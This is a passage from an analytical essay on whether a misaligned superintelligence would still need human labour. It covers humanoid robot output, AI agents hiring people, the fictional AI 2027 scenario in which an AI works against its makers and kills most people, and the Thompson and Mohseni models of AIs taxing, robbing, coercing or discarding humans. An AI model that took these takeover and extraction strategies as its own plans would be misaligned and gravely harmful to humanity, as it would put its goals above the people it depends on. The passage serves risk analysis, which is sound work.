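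Clara Collier, who moderated the discussion, cited roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't yet have sensors that can record what a hand feels, so there is little data from which a robot could learn how to use one. She also gave the usual reply, that a robot may not need to copy the hand. Self-driving cars, for example, make up for weak cameras with laser scanners and radar. There has been some progress on touch. According to International Business Times' *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026*, the fingertips of the latest robot from the American company Figure AI can detect a force of three grams, though sensing force is only one of the things a hand does.

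Hands may matter less than they seem to. Lee himself says that if cheap and reliable robots had poor hands, people could redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs. An AI in charge of the factories could do this too, and it wouldn't have to keep the old knobs for human operators.

Durability may be the harder problem. Lee says a typical prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Batteries now last a little longer than he describes. According to International Business Times, the newest Atlas robot from Boston Dynamics runs for four hours.

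AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* gives a more hopeful calculation. If a $30,000 robot works around the clock and replaces one worker who earns $30 an hour, it pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. But it saves $5,040 a week (168 hours at $30), so if an elbow motor fails every week and each repair costs more than that, the robot never pays for itself.

An AI that owned everything would budget robot time and materials instead of dollars. Suppose a robot breaks down after every seven days of work. If another robot can fix it in a day, repairs take one day of robot labor for every seven days of useful work, which an AI could easily accept. If each repair takes seven days, half of all robot labor goes to repairs. So weekly breakdowns wouldn't keep humans employed for long unless the repairs were slow or needed human hands.

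### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Lee also asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks stayed. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine, and much of this knowledge isn't in any book.

Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge by then, because automating chip production is so profitable, and that future AIs will be better at learning an unfamiliar job by reading, experimenting and doing it badly at first. Lee isn't sure about the profit. He doubts that a factory would run much faster without its staff, and he assumes that its routine jobs are already automated. Cotra replies that the profit would come from building more factories, since demand for AI chips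 exceeds what the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC can supply. Lee accepts that companies will try to automate chip production.

His thought experiment shows that an AI would be foolish to lose the experts suddenly, but not that it would need them for decades. An AI that planned ahead would need their knowledge only until it had learned the job, which it could do by watching them work, questioning them and practicing while they were still there to correct its mistakes.

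### A route through biology

Lee thinks human bodies may have abilities that machines made of steel and plastic can't match. A cut finger heals, for example. Aircraft outperform birds in many ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. This is one reason he allows that AI might never become self-sufficient.

Cotra draws nearly the opposite conclusion from biology. She suggests that a superintelligence might skip robots and direct people and machines in laboratories to develop small, partly biological devices that copy themselves. In her original post, she imagines AIs eventually running on microscopic machines that resemble bacteria, reproduce within hours and are made of common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

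Bacteria copy themselves in hours with no mines, ports or welders, but that doesn't show that anyone could soon design one that also runs an AI or builds a power station. Lee grants that a smart enough AI would probably work something out, but he expects a new technology of this kind to take decades. There is hardly any evidence to settle this. If Cotra is right, though, people could stop being necessary while robots were still rare and clumsy, so counting robots would give little warning.

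### How many robots there are

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots the world makes. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* reports Counterpoint Research's estimate for the first half of 2026. A Vietnamese news report, An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*, gives a lower estimate by Smart Analytics Global. Two Chinese industry bodies claim much higher numbers, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) and Liao Yifan's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

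| Estimate for January to June 2026 | Humanoid robots shipped |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global, worldwide | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research, worldwide | over 22,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, Chinese makers only | over 30,000 |
| Industry body headed by Zhang Feng, China only | over 40,000 |

Differing definitions of "humanoid" may explain part of the gap. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that the market leader, Agibot, sells some models on wheels, and that its rival Unitree complains these aren't humanoids. By every estimate, output is tiny next to the human workforce, but the two research firms agree that it has grown very fast. Smart Analytics Global counted only 5,100 humanoids in the first half of 2025.

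Most of these robots do little that an AI would need. El Diario Web gives Counterpoint's breakdown by use: entertainment and shows 33.6 percent, data production and research 27 percent, guiding visitors in public places 19 percent, manufacturing 12.8 percent and logistics 4.9 percent. Counterpoint had earlier forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72 percent of new robots in 2027, according to Bug's Croatian report *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica*. To meet that forecast, manufacturing and logistics would have to quadruple their combined share by then.

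International Business Times reports that in one of the better-documented factory trials, Figure AI's robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours over 11 months at BMW's plant in South Carolina. They loaded about 72 parts an hour and worked only about two-thirds of the hours that one full-time employee would work in the same period.

An AI in an American data center also couldn't count on robots in Shanghai to fix its cooling pumps. Nearly all humanoid robots come from China, and in July 2026 the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoid and four-legged models, as An ninh Thủ đô reports.

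Still, the growth in humanoid robots is some evidence against Lee's view. He told Asterisk that a rapid rise in their number, "even if they’re not amazing", would be a sign that he was wrong. Their number is rising rapidly, although their abilities are still limited. He would also want to see robots become cheaper and easier to repair. Unitree sells its small G1 for about $13,500, but public figures on repairs are much harder to find than sales figures.

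### Twelve doublings

Suppose the world makes 20,000 humanoid robots a year, slightly more than Counterpoint's figure of 16,000 for 2025, and wants to make 100 million. If *n* is the number of times that output must double, then

20,000 × 2ⁿ = 100,000,000

so 2ⁿ is 5,000 and *n* is about 12.3. One doubling a year would take about 12 years, and two a year about 6. Because growth compounds, starting with twice as many robots would save only one doubling.

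Output recently grew at close to the faster rate, rising from 5,100 robots to 19,100 in a year, or almost two doublings. Forecasters expect growth to slow. Smart Analytics Global predicts 60,000 robots for 2026 and 500,000 for 2030, about three doublings in four years. At that pace, output would reach 100 million a year around 2040.

Lee's own estimate fits these numbers fairly well. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the necessary human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots. He disagrees with Cotra mainly about whether to count those years from now. She thinks existing robots may already be good enough for a better AI to use, in which case production is already under way, but he thinks nobody has built the right prototype yet.

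An AI that only wanted to replace the people in its own supply chain might not need 100 million robots. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AI systems. If the number is 20 million, each working 40 hours a week, fewer than 5 million robots working around the clock could do the same hours of work. A factory system that started at 20,000 robots a year would be making 5 million a year after eight doublings, instead of twelve. The calculation is optimistic, since it assumes that the robots match people at every task and never stop for repairs.

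### Cameras and earpieces

An AI might direct people's manual work long before robots can do everything. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill, who research the effects of advanced AI at Forethought, describe three phases of very fast industrial growth. In the first, AI directs human labor. In the second, robots and factories build more of themselves. In the third, machines assemble products atom by atom.

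In the arrangement Cotra describes, people with no special training wear head-mounted cameras and earpieces. The AI sees what they see and talks them through each step, so a chip factory no longer needs workers who understand chips. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace people at a reasonable cost, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

Good instructions from an AI could make human workers much more productive. In a discussion of *The industrial explosion*, a Forethought analysis of AI-driven industrial growth, a reader relays David Manheim's objection that it relies too much on the assumption that workers' abilities follow a bell curve. On a bell curve, few people are far above average, so bringing everyone up to the level of the best raises output only modestly. If the best workers are many times better than average, good instructions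 could raise it far more. That would make people more useful to an AI for a while, but it would also help factories build their replacements sooner.

Cotra and Lee disagree most sharply about how many people this stage would require. Cotra suggests that thousands might be enough if millions of robots did most of the work and people handled only the awkward tasks that remained. Lee thinks it would take millions, perhaps tens or hundreds of millions. He lists miners, loggers, people who climb telephone poles and people who crawl under floors to connect cables. They can't all live in one town, because if an AI needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine when the machinery jams.

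The number of people an AI would need depends largely on how many separate places need a person on hand. Keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five people working 40-hour weeks, allowing a little for illness. Globaia's atlas marks 394 actual sites. One post at each would take about 2,000 people, which is in Cotra's range. But the atlas covers only critical stages and leaves out most of the poles and crawl spaces. If the true number of posts were 4 million, the AI would need 20 million people, plus others to feed and house them.

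Growth could also keep up the number of people needed. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job, hire a human for the rest and then expand the whole system. If robots do 99 percent of the work and the industry grows a hundredfold, the remaining 1 percent takes as many people as the entire job did before.

The number of people an AI would need matters to Cotra because a small workforce is easier to control. An AI that needed tens of millions of people would depend on something like a whole society cooperating, and a strike or sabotage could seriously damage it. If it needed only a thousand, it could manage with a few willing people and threaten the others.

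Whatever the number, the AI might have no use for its workers' children. If robots were going to take over the work within 20 years, most adults already alive could do it until then. An AI interested only in labor would then have as little reason to raise a new generation as farmers with new tractors had to breed more horses.

### AI agents that already hire people

Small versions of this arrangement exist. The website RentAHuman launched in February 2026 so that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, could pay people for physical work. Semafor mentions offers of $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington and $100 an hour to play exhibition badminton. It also describes an agent that was helping to run a convention, found that the beer was running low, and paid someone to deliver more.

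The site has attracted many more workers than jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, found 303 listings on February 20, with places for 12,049 workers. The company claimed 539,000 registered workers, or about 45 for every place. An Ars Technica reporter earned nothing in two days on the site (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026).

It is also hard to tell how many of the employers are AIs. A third of the listings came in through software connections instead of the ordinary website, but Mehta and Deshkumar point out that a person could have been using the software. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks from a May 31 snapshot, nearly all from RentAHuman. Just under half required physical action, and requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779. Only 72 had a label naming an agent or bot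 as the employer, and the labels are unreliable. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, cautions against generalizing from such early measurements until researchers have repeated them elsewhere.

RentAHuman predicts in its company profile at Y Combinator, a startup investor, that AI will create more human work. The profile lists collecting data for robotics companies among the site's current uses, so some of the people on the site may be helping to build machines that will do similar jobs without them.

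Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, has let its agents hire people. According to Fortune (2026), when the company's café needed a barista, the lead agent posted the job, screened résumés, held phone interviews and made offers. Luna, the agent that runs the company's shop in San Francisco, hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay.

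Luna hasn't been a great manager. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Andon Labs gave it $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, and that it soon botched staff schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. Good Morning America reported that the shop had initially spent about $15,000 on stock and made about $2,000 in sales, and that its lease was about $7,500 a month. By August, Pirate Wires was reporting that the shop had dismissed a worker. Another worker called it the easiest job he had ever had, partly because his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity".

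An AI can already find people willing to do physical work for it without threatening anyone, and finding them seems to be the easy part. Luna's record is poor evidence about a superintelligence, which would presumably avoid mistakes like ordering the wrong amount of stock. But it shows that today's agents are far from being able to talk a novice through repairing a chip-making machine.

### The order of events in AI 2027

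AI 2027 is a fictional scenario about the near future of AI, with two endings. It is useful here because a scenario this detailed has to specify when a misaligned AI would stop needing people and what it would do until then. It is not evidence that any of these events will happen.

In the race ending, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using an AI despite signs that it is working against its makers. The AI designs a more capable successor that is loyal to it, and by 2028 the successor advises the important governments and companies. The United States and China set up special economic zones for new factories. High salaries draw displaced workers into the American zones, where the successor directs every detail of construction through the workers' smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million new robots a month.

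That is far faster than anything in the production figures so far. Counterpoint's estimate for early 2026 works out at fewer than 4,000 robots a month. Reaching a million a month by the end of 2028 would take about eight doublings in under three years, or one every four months, while recent output has doubled about every six. In the scenario, a superintelligence achieves this by converting existing factories, much as governments converted car plants to make aircraft in the Second World War. The economy of the zones would double in about a year on its own, but it grows faster by trading with the human economy outside. People are therefore still useful as suppliers after robots have taken over much of the work inside the zones.

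During 2029 the American and Chinese AIs agree on a common successor, and people realize they are obsolete. A few niche industries still sell to the robot economy. Most other people either go through the motions of their old jobs or live on a generous income from the state. In mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, sends drones after the survivors and scans the victims' brains for possible later use.

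The AI kills people months after human labor has stopped mattering. It waits because more power makes success more certain, and it acts when people get in the way of its factories and solar panels. In the terms of the inequality, *B* is already near zero in 2029, but *U* is still small while there is empty land and ocean to build on. People die once the robots have filled most of that space and the land people live on has become worth taking.

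## Two economic models of a superintelligence that could rob its human suppliers

An AI could become strong enough to take whatever people make long before it could make the same things itself. During that time, if it took everything people had one year, they would produce less the next, leaving less for the AI. The economist Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that this incentive to hold back would protect people surprisingly well. Aydin Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, is more pessimistic, mainly because he assumes that the AI needs people less as it grows more capable.

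### An AI that wants zinc

Thompson imagines a misaligned superintelligence that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which people own, and it can buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson works through four games, with people's position getting weaker from one game to the next.

At first, a government can still punish the AI by fining it, capping its electricity or cutting off its internet access. The AI would most like to steal without being punished, but it would rather buy than steal and be punished. Its choice therefore depends on whether it expects people to punish theft. Suppose a theft costs them 10, while recovering the zinc and punishing the AI costs 4. They would punish the theft, and the AI foresees this and buys the zinc. If recovery and punishment cost 15 instead, they would let the theft go, so the AI steals. Thompson adds that people might sensibly tolerate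 some theft, just as societies tolerate some crime because preventing all of it would cost too much.

In the next game, the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but equally strong AIs control the neighboring areas. People can move part of their zinc production to a rival's area, and if the local AI ever takes everything, they leave for good. An AI that cares enough about later years therefore takes little enough zinc that people stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

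This market works only if some rival AI would take less from people. Thompson suggests that a rival might do so because it has less use for zinc or is more benevolent. People must also be able to move to that rival, and they can take their skills with them but not a mine or a field. Finally, the AIs must keep competing. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, commenting on Matthew Barnett's essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), argues that AIs with no concern for people could all gain by agreeing to wipe them out and divide their property, and he expects very capable AIs to manage such an agreement. Thompson accepts that AIs might collude, which is one reason he goes on to consider a game in which people cannot escape.

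### Why a monopolist might tax

In the third game, a single AI rules everyone. It never buys zinc, because taking it is always cheaper, but it can choose how much to take. People have little reason to mine more if it seizes everything, but they keep working if it takes a moderate tax every year. Thompson borrows this argument from the economist Mancur Olson, who used it to explain why a secure dictator may plunder less than a passing bandit.

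Let *S* be the AI's gain in the year it seizes everything, *T* the yearly tax, and *s* the yearly gain after a seizure. The discount factor δ is a number between 0 and 1 for how much the AI values a gain next year relative to the same gain now. Taxing forever is worth

*T* + δ*T* + δ²*T* + … = *T* / (1 − δ)

and seizing everything at once is worth

*S* + δ*s* + δ²*s* + … = *S* + δ*s* / (1 − δ)

Taxing is at least as good if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives *T* ≥ *S* − δ*S* + δ*s*, which rearranges to

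δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

One way to understand the condition is to suppose that the AI puts off the robbery for a year. If it taxes this year instead of seizing everything, it gives up *S* − *T* now, but it can seize everything next year and get *S* instead of *s*. If the delay is worthwhile this year, it will be worthwhile next year for the same reason, so the AI never seizes everything.

Suppose *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 5. The AI gives up 70 this year to gain 95 next year, so it taxes if δ is at least 70/95, or about 0.74.

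Thompson expects a superintelligence to pass such a test easily. It can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future. He is wary of proposals to build AIs that care only about the near future. Their supporters hope that a short-sighted AI would be less inclined to seek power or resist being shut down. Thompson replies that if it became powerful anyway, it would have every reason to take what it could.

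δ also depends on how fast the AI can make its resources grow. Even an AI that cared equally about every year would prefer zinc now if it could use the zinc to build more factories. Thompson doesn't make this argument, but his formula can be used to estimate the effect. A discount factor of 0.74 corresponds to a return of about 36 percent a year. If the AI could make seized resources grow faster than that, and the tax stayed at 30, it would do better to seize everything. In the AI 2027 scenario, the robot economy could double in about a year without outside help, which corresponds to a δ of 0.5. Taxing is then worth 60 and seizing 105. So a very patient AI might still rob people during a period of rapid growth, which is also when it is likely to be gaining the power to do so.

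Thompson also thinks a monopolist might limit itself. Kings sometimes accepted limits on their power so that their subjects would invest more, and an AI could likewise announce a fixed tax rate or a maximum share it would take. People who believed it might open new mines. But nobody could force the AI to keep its word, so it would do so only while it wanted the mines to stay open.

### Robots on the seized land

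All of this assumes that *T* is greater than *s*. Thompson argues that it is because people who have lost everything won't work as hard, and because the seizure may damage their ability to produce. That is reasonable if the land stays in their hands or lies idle, but an AI with robots could use the robots to work the mines.

Thompson doesn't consider this case. The figures below extend his formula to it. *S* stays at 100 and *T* at 30, but *s* is now what robots on the seized land would produce each year, minus the cost of building and running them.

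| Yearly gain after seizure (*s*) | Lowest δ at which taxing pays |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.93 |
| 29 | 0.99 |
| 30 or more | none below 1 |

If the robots yield 40 a year, the AI gets 100 instead of 30 in the first year and 40 instead of 30 in every later year. Seizing is better every year, so even a very patient AI would do better to seize than to tax. In the inequality *B* > *U* + *R*, *T* is the benefit of keeping people, and *s* is the part of their upkeep that comes from giving up better uses of their land. By assuming that *T* exceeds *s*, Thompson therefore assumes much of what needs to be shown, namely that people produce more for the AI than their land would without them.

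Robots would probably improve over several years, and the AI could tax people in the meantime. Suppose δ is 0.95. The AI puts off the seizure as long as 0.95 × (100 − *s*) is at least 70, where *s* is next year's robot yield, so it seizes everything once *s* passes about 26. People still bring in more each year than the robots would at that point, but the one-time gain from the seizure makes up for the difference. The tax would have been 30 in every year until then, so people would have had no warning from their tax bills.

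An AI could make this comparison separately for each mine or farm. It would keep people longest where robots worked badly, and perhaps only there. Thompson treats humanity as a single player, so his model doesn't estimate how many people would survive.

### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last game, the AI gets only one chance to take anything, perhaps because several AIs have shaky claims to the same people. It therefore has no future taxes to protect. Thompson takes his solution from Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007), which studies trade in west central Africa in the second half of the nineteenth century.

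Caravans, often of 70 or 80 people, traveled inland from the coast of Angola to get ivory, rubber and beeswax. They controlled the supply of guns, most of the villages they visited had no defenses, and they could be back at the coast before anyone caught up with them. Some of them robbed villages, but villagers learned to make robbery unprofitable by keeping very little in stock. A trader who wanted ivory had to pay a hunter in advance and come back for the tusks, and one German traveler reported that traders waited months or even years. Cloth, alcohol and tobacco were good forms of payment, since the villagers soon used them up and the trader couldn't take them back.

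The debt also gave the trader a reason to keep the hunter alive. Leeson points out that a caravan that had lent goods to a village would want to protect it from other caravans. His evidence comes from the reports of about 20 European travelers, so it leaves out the villagers' own accounts. But he notes that by the end of the century, producers in the remote interior were supplying close to $4 million a year of Angola's exports, which would be hard to explain if robbery had been the norm.

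Thompson replaces the ivory with zinc. If people mine a large surplus, the AI steals it, so they mine only what they need for themselves. The AI can now steal that small amount, ignore people and do something else worth *I*, or pay in advance for zinc that will be worth *E* when it arrives. It pays in advance if

β*E* ≥ *I*

where β is the discount factor for the wait between payment and delivery. If *E* is 80 and *I* is 60, β has to be at least 0.75. People deliver the zinc because the AI would otherwise come back and take what little they have.

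Withholding future output works only if the AI can't get the output some other way. The caravans wanted rubber that was still in the forest, and they relied on local people to collect it. An AI with mining robots could dig the zinc itself. This would raise *I*, because the AI could ignore people and still get zinc. Once *I* exceeded *E*, the AI would have no reason to pay anyone in advance, however patient it was.

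Leeson also notes that keeping stocks low gave poor protection against traders who wanted slaves, because a village could leave its rubber on the trees but couldn't do without its people. Travelers rarely mentioned credit in the first half of the century, when slaves were a major export, and often mentioned it in the second, when ivory, rubber and wax had become more important. This limit matters even more for a superintelligence that wants human labor, because it could seize miners, as the traders seized slaves, and threaten them until they dug. Thompson's AI can only trade with people, steal from them or ignore them, so his game leaves out forced labor.

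The price might also be low. Leeson reasons that a caravan with no competitors could have paid villagers barely more than they needed to live on. Villagers could get better terms where caravans competed. One explorer complained that people on a busy route already had so much cloth that they refused to sell him anything or asked more than he could afford.

### Enslavement and bribes

Thompson concludes that full robbery can happen only if people cannot punish the AI, they have nowhere to go, and the AI is impatient. He treats enslavement as a form of taxation in which the AI owns people's output and pays them no market wage. A patient owner would give its slaves food, health care and education if that raised the total it could extract over time, and it would avoid torture that reduced their output. Thompson sees this as "a shield against gratuitous cruelty".

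An AI owner with a long-term interest in output would have no reason for gratuitous cruelty, but it would have a reason for any cruelty that made people more productive. Slave-owners in the Americas had the same interest, and they whipped people to get more output. Education is an uncertain benefit too, since the AI would weigh the better work of educated slaves against the risk that they would resist.

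Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting their air. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, if both sides could agree on terms and enforce them cheaply. The economist Ronald Coase showed that a factory and its neighbors can sometimes settle such a dispute this way. People would be willing to pay more to stop greater harm. But a factory owner wants the neighbors' money and can't lawfully take it, whereas a self-sufficient AI would have little use for anything people could offer and could take anything it did want.

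### How much dependence is enough

Mohseni's model treats the AI's need for people as a variable. He asks whether humans and AI could have a lasting mutualism, biologists' term for a relationship that benefits both partners. He counts people as benefiting if they are better off than they were before AI.

One unit of resources is divided between the two sides. People get a share *x* and the AI gets the rest. Three quantities decide what happens:

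- θ is the AI's independence, meaning the fraction of its full productivity that it would have without people. At θ = 0 it can do nothing alone, and at θ = 1 it loses nothing by their absence.
- *x̄* is the share that sustains human labor and the institutions and infrastructure it depends on.
- *x*ₕ is the share that leaves people exactly as well off as they were before AI.

The last of these can be well below 1, because AI can make resources more productive when humans use them. In Mohseni's main example, people get three times as much from each unit as before, so a third of the resources gives them as much as all of them used to. Mohseni also sets *x̄* at 0.05 in this example.

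If people get at least *x̄*, the AI's output is κ(1 − *x*), where κ is its capability. If they get less, its output falls to κθ(1 − *x*). An AI that doesn't care about people would do best without them by keeping everything, which yields κθ. So it gains from an arrangement with them only if

κ(1 − *x*) > κθ

or *x* < 1 − θ. People, meanwhile, benefit only if *x* is greater than *x*ₕ, and the AI gets their help only if *x* is at least *x̄*. A share that satisfies everyone exists only if

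θ < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*ₕ)

With Mohseni's numbers, θ has to be below two-thirds. Capability cancels out because it multiplies what the AI gets both with and without people. In this part of the model, a more capable AI is worse for people only if it is also more independent.

The AI could have a reason to keep people even when this condition fails. Mohseni doesn't state that limit as a separate result, but it can be derived from his payoff function. If the AI gives people only *x̄*, its output is κ(1 − *x̄*), compared with κθ if it keeps everything for itself. Bare upkeep therefore pays as long as

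θ < 1 − *x̄*

which in his example means up to 0.95.

| Independence (θ) | An AI that doesn't care about people |
|---|---|
| Below 0.67 | could gain from an arrangement that also benefits people |
| 0.67 to 0.95 | gains by keeping people, but only if they are worse off than before AI |
| Above 0.95 | does better without them |

In the middle range, an AI providing only bare upkeep would keep people in much poorer conditions than today's. On Mohseni's scale for human well-being, the world before AI scores 0.63 and a share of 0.05 scores about 0.14. The condition for bare upkeep is also *B* > *U*, with both sides measured as fractions of the AI's full output. Here *B*, the output the AI would lose without people, is 1 − θ, and *U*, the output people use up, is *x̄*.

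The exact figures mean little, since *x̄* could be far from 0.05. Mohseni also assumes that the AI's productivity would drop suddenly if people got slightly less than *x̄*, though they would probably just do a little less work. But the gap between the two limits doesn't depend on these details. Whenever people need more to be as well off as before than they need to keep working, there is a stage at which the AI would keep them but leave them worse off than if it had never been built.

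### What bargaining leaves people

Below two-thirds independence, people could get a good deal, but they may not. Mohseni uses a standard theory of bargaining in which each side can count only on what it would have if the two failed to agree, called its disagreement point. For people, that may be much less than they had before AI existed, because without an agreement the AI could still attack them or buy up the land and energy they rely on.

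Suppose people would lose half their former well-being if talks broke down. On a scale where the world before AI scores 0.63, they would accept any deal that gave them more than 0.32. In Mohseni's model, as the AI comes to hold all the bargaining power, people's payoff approaches the larger of what they would get without a deal and what bare upkeep provides. In this case it approaches 0.32, even at θ = 0, when the AI depends on people completely.

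Byrnes gives a grimmer example in his exchange with Barnett. As a war against humanity became less risky for AIs and people had less to trade, the terms the AIs offered would get worse. In the end the AIs might offer people a painless death in return for not resisting, which both sides would still prefer to a war.

Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of values for the quantities in his model. In 62 percent of them, some division of resources would have benefited both sides, but the two sides agreed on one in only 37 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't forecasts, but they show that bargaining power matters a great deal in this model and that being needed is often not enough to secure an agreement.

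He also follows one path along which the AI becomes steadily more capable and independent and gains bargaining power. People stop benefiting 27 percent of the way along, when the AI is only about one-third independent. A deal that benefits both sides remains possible until 63 percent, and by the derivation above, bare upkeep remains worthwhile until 94 percent. For about two-thirds of the path, then, people would be useful to an AI that had made them worse off. These percentages are positions on an imaginary path, not dates, and when an AI might actually reach full independence depends largely on robots.

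#### Rival buyers and rival sellers

Competition among AIs helps people in this model, as it does in Thompson's second game. AIs that want people as partners bid up the share they offer, but none will offer more than 1 − θ, the value of what people add. When θ is 0.9, that is a tenth of the resources, less than the third that people need in Mohseni's example. Mohseni adds that copies of the same model, or AIs run by the same company, may not compete at all.

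Competition among people has the opposite effect. If two towns can each supply all the zinc an AI needs, and one asks for more than it would have without a deal, the other can ask for slightly less and win the contract. They undercut each other until the winner gets no more than it would have without a deal. Mohseni shows that this happens however badly the AI needs the zinc. He concludes that an AI's dependence on people protects them only if they control something it can't buy elsewhere, either because one group holds it or because all the suppliers act together.

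The people who run a chip factory might therefore keep their standard of living while almost everyone else lost theirs. In one of Mohseni's calculations, 5 percent of the population controls what the AI depends on and stays better off than before AI until θ reaches about 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about anyone. By the time θ is 0.5, everyone else stays better off only if the AI cares about them a good deal. He notes that the gap arises because he gave the majority less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict, but both assumptions are plausible for people the AI could easily replace.

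The result about towns also bears on how many people would survive. If an AI needed only one of ten identical towns, it would have no use for the other nine except as replacements or as a way to keep the price down.

#### Damage and promises

People could also have some leverage if they could damage the AI. Mohseni adds the damage, as a fraction of the AI's full output, to 1 − θ. Unless the total exceeds *x*ₕ, an AI that doesn't care about people won't leave them better off than before. In his example, once the AI is fully independent, people would have to be able to destroy more than a third of its output. That gets harder as the AI's economy grows, because losing one power station matters much less to an AI with a thousand than to one with three. An AI that left people alone only because they were dangerous would still be better off without them.

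An agreement made early, while the AI still needs help, may be hard to enforce later. Mohseni models this in two stages. In the first, people can still halt the development of a more independent AI, and they will do so if they expect the later deal to be worse than the present one. A halt may leave both sides poorer than a fair deal would have, so even the AI would gain if it could make a promise that people believed. But the AI might later outthink whoever was enforcing that promise. Thompson's idea of an AI that limits its own taxes has the same weakness once the AI's power is growing.

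### Mohseni's replies to critics

Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, descend from bacteria that once lived on their own, and they have survived inside much larger cells for more than a billion years. Mohseni replies that such partnerships last for one of two reasons. One is that the stronger partner still needs the weaker one, which disappears once it is no longer needed. A single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria entirely after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had done. Working horses, his other example, declined for much the same reason.

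Alternatively, the stronger partner may control the weaker one's reproduction, as people do with farm animals. Most of the genes that mitochondria once had are now in the cell's nucleus, so the cell largely controls its mitochondria. A similar arrangement between AI and humans could last a very long time, but the humans would be in the position of livestock. Mohseni's reply is persuasive about the comparison itself, but it also supports the view that an AI might keep people alive for a long time without benefiting them.

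Other critics point to institutions, such as laws that might protect people's property, or suggest that AI might remain a tool with no goals of its own. Mohseni answers that if AI is a tool, people have to worry about whoever controls it. He adds that somebody would have to enforce the laws after people have lost their leverage. The enforcer might be another AI, in which case its attitude to people matters, or a restriction built into the AI itself, which he counts as a form of alignment.

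Another objection is that in a vastly larger economy, a comfortable life for everyone might take only a tiny fraction of the resources. Mohseni agrees that it might, but an AI that gained nothing from people and cared nothing for them would still lose a little by providing it. Growth helps people if the AI cares about them slightly, because that may be enough for it to accept a small loss. Growth helps less if the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that the value it gets from extra resources keeps growing without limit compared with their value to people. Mohseni admits that this assumption could be false, but if it is true, he finds that a fully independent AI would leave people as well off as before only if it cared about them almost to the exclusion of its own goal.

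Barnett makes the strongest case that people could be safe without being useful. In a reply to Byrnes, he argues that as humans lose influence, it gets easier for AIs to harm them but "less important to do so". He gives the example of hunter-gatherers, who hardly ever stand in the way of anyone's plans today, so hardly anyone has a reason to work against them. If they controlled the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to fight them.

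Barnett is mostly talking about *R*, the inequality's term for the risk people pose, and he is probably right that it would fall. But *U* could rise at the same time. Farmers and ranchers took most of the land that hunter-gatherers once used because they wanted the land, not because hunter-gatherers threatened their governments. Barnett recognizes a similar worry about wild animals, which people often kill by clearing forests, without meaning them any harm. He doubts that AIs would treat humans this way. He expects AI to create so much new wealth that even an AI able to extort money from people would leave them no worse off than if AI had never existed. Mohseni's bargaining results directly challenge that expectation, because an AI with enough bargaining power doesn't have to offer people a better deal, even though the new wealth makes one possible.

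Mohseni accepts part of Barnett's argument. He agrees that if an AI can get everything it wants without taking anything from people, they lose nothing when it stops needing them. He also agrees that an AI with limited goals would have little reason to harm people who wanted only enough to live on. People who also wanted the power to correct the AI would need it to care about them enough to allow that. If the AI's goals were open-ended, he doubts that people could keep what they have. He thinks the AI could deprive them of it without a war, just by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

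## Human-made data for training AI

Training data, the examples from which an AI system learns, can be reused indefinitely, unlike a material such as zinc that gets used up. People have already produced an enormous amount of it, and an AI could store copies without keeping anyone alive. Living people would be useful as a source of training data only if the AI wanted data they hadn't produced yet.

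### An archive and a flow

Most of what today's language models learn from people comes from archived text. Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in books, web pages and computer code. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) report that Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for its first Llama model and 15 trillion for its third. They cite an estimate that about a quadrillion tokens of text are available.

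Developers then pay people to rate the model's answers and pay experts to demonstrate good ones. Customers supply more data just by using the product, for example when they correct an answer or rephrase a question.

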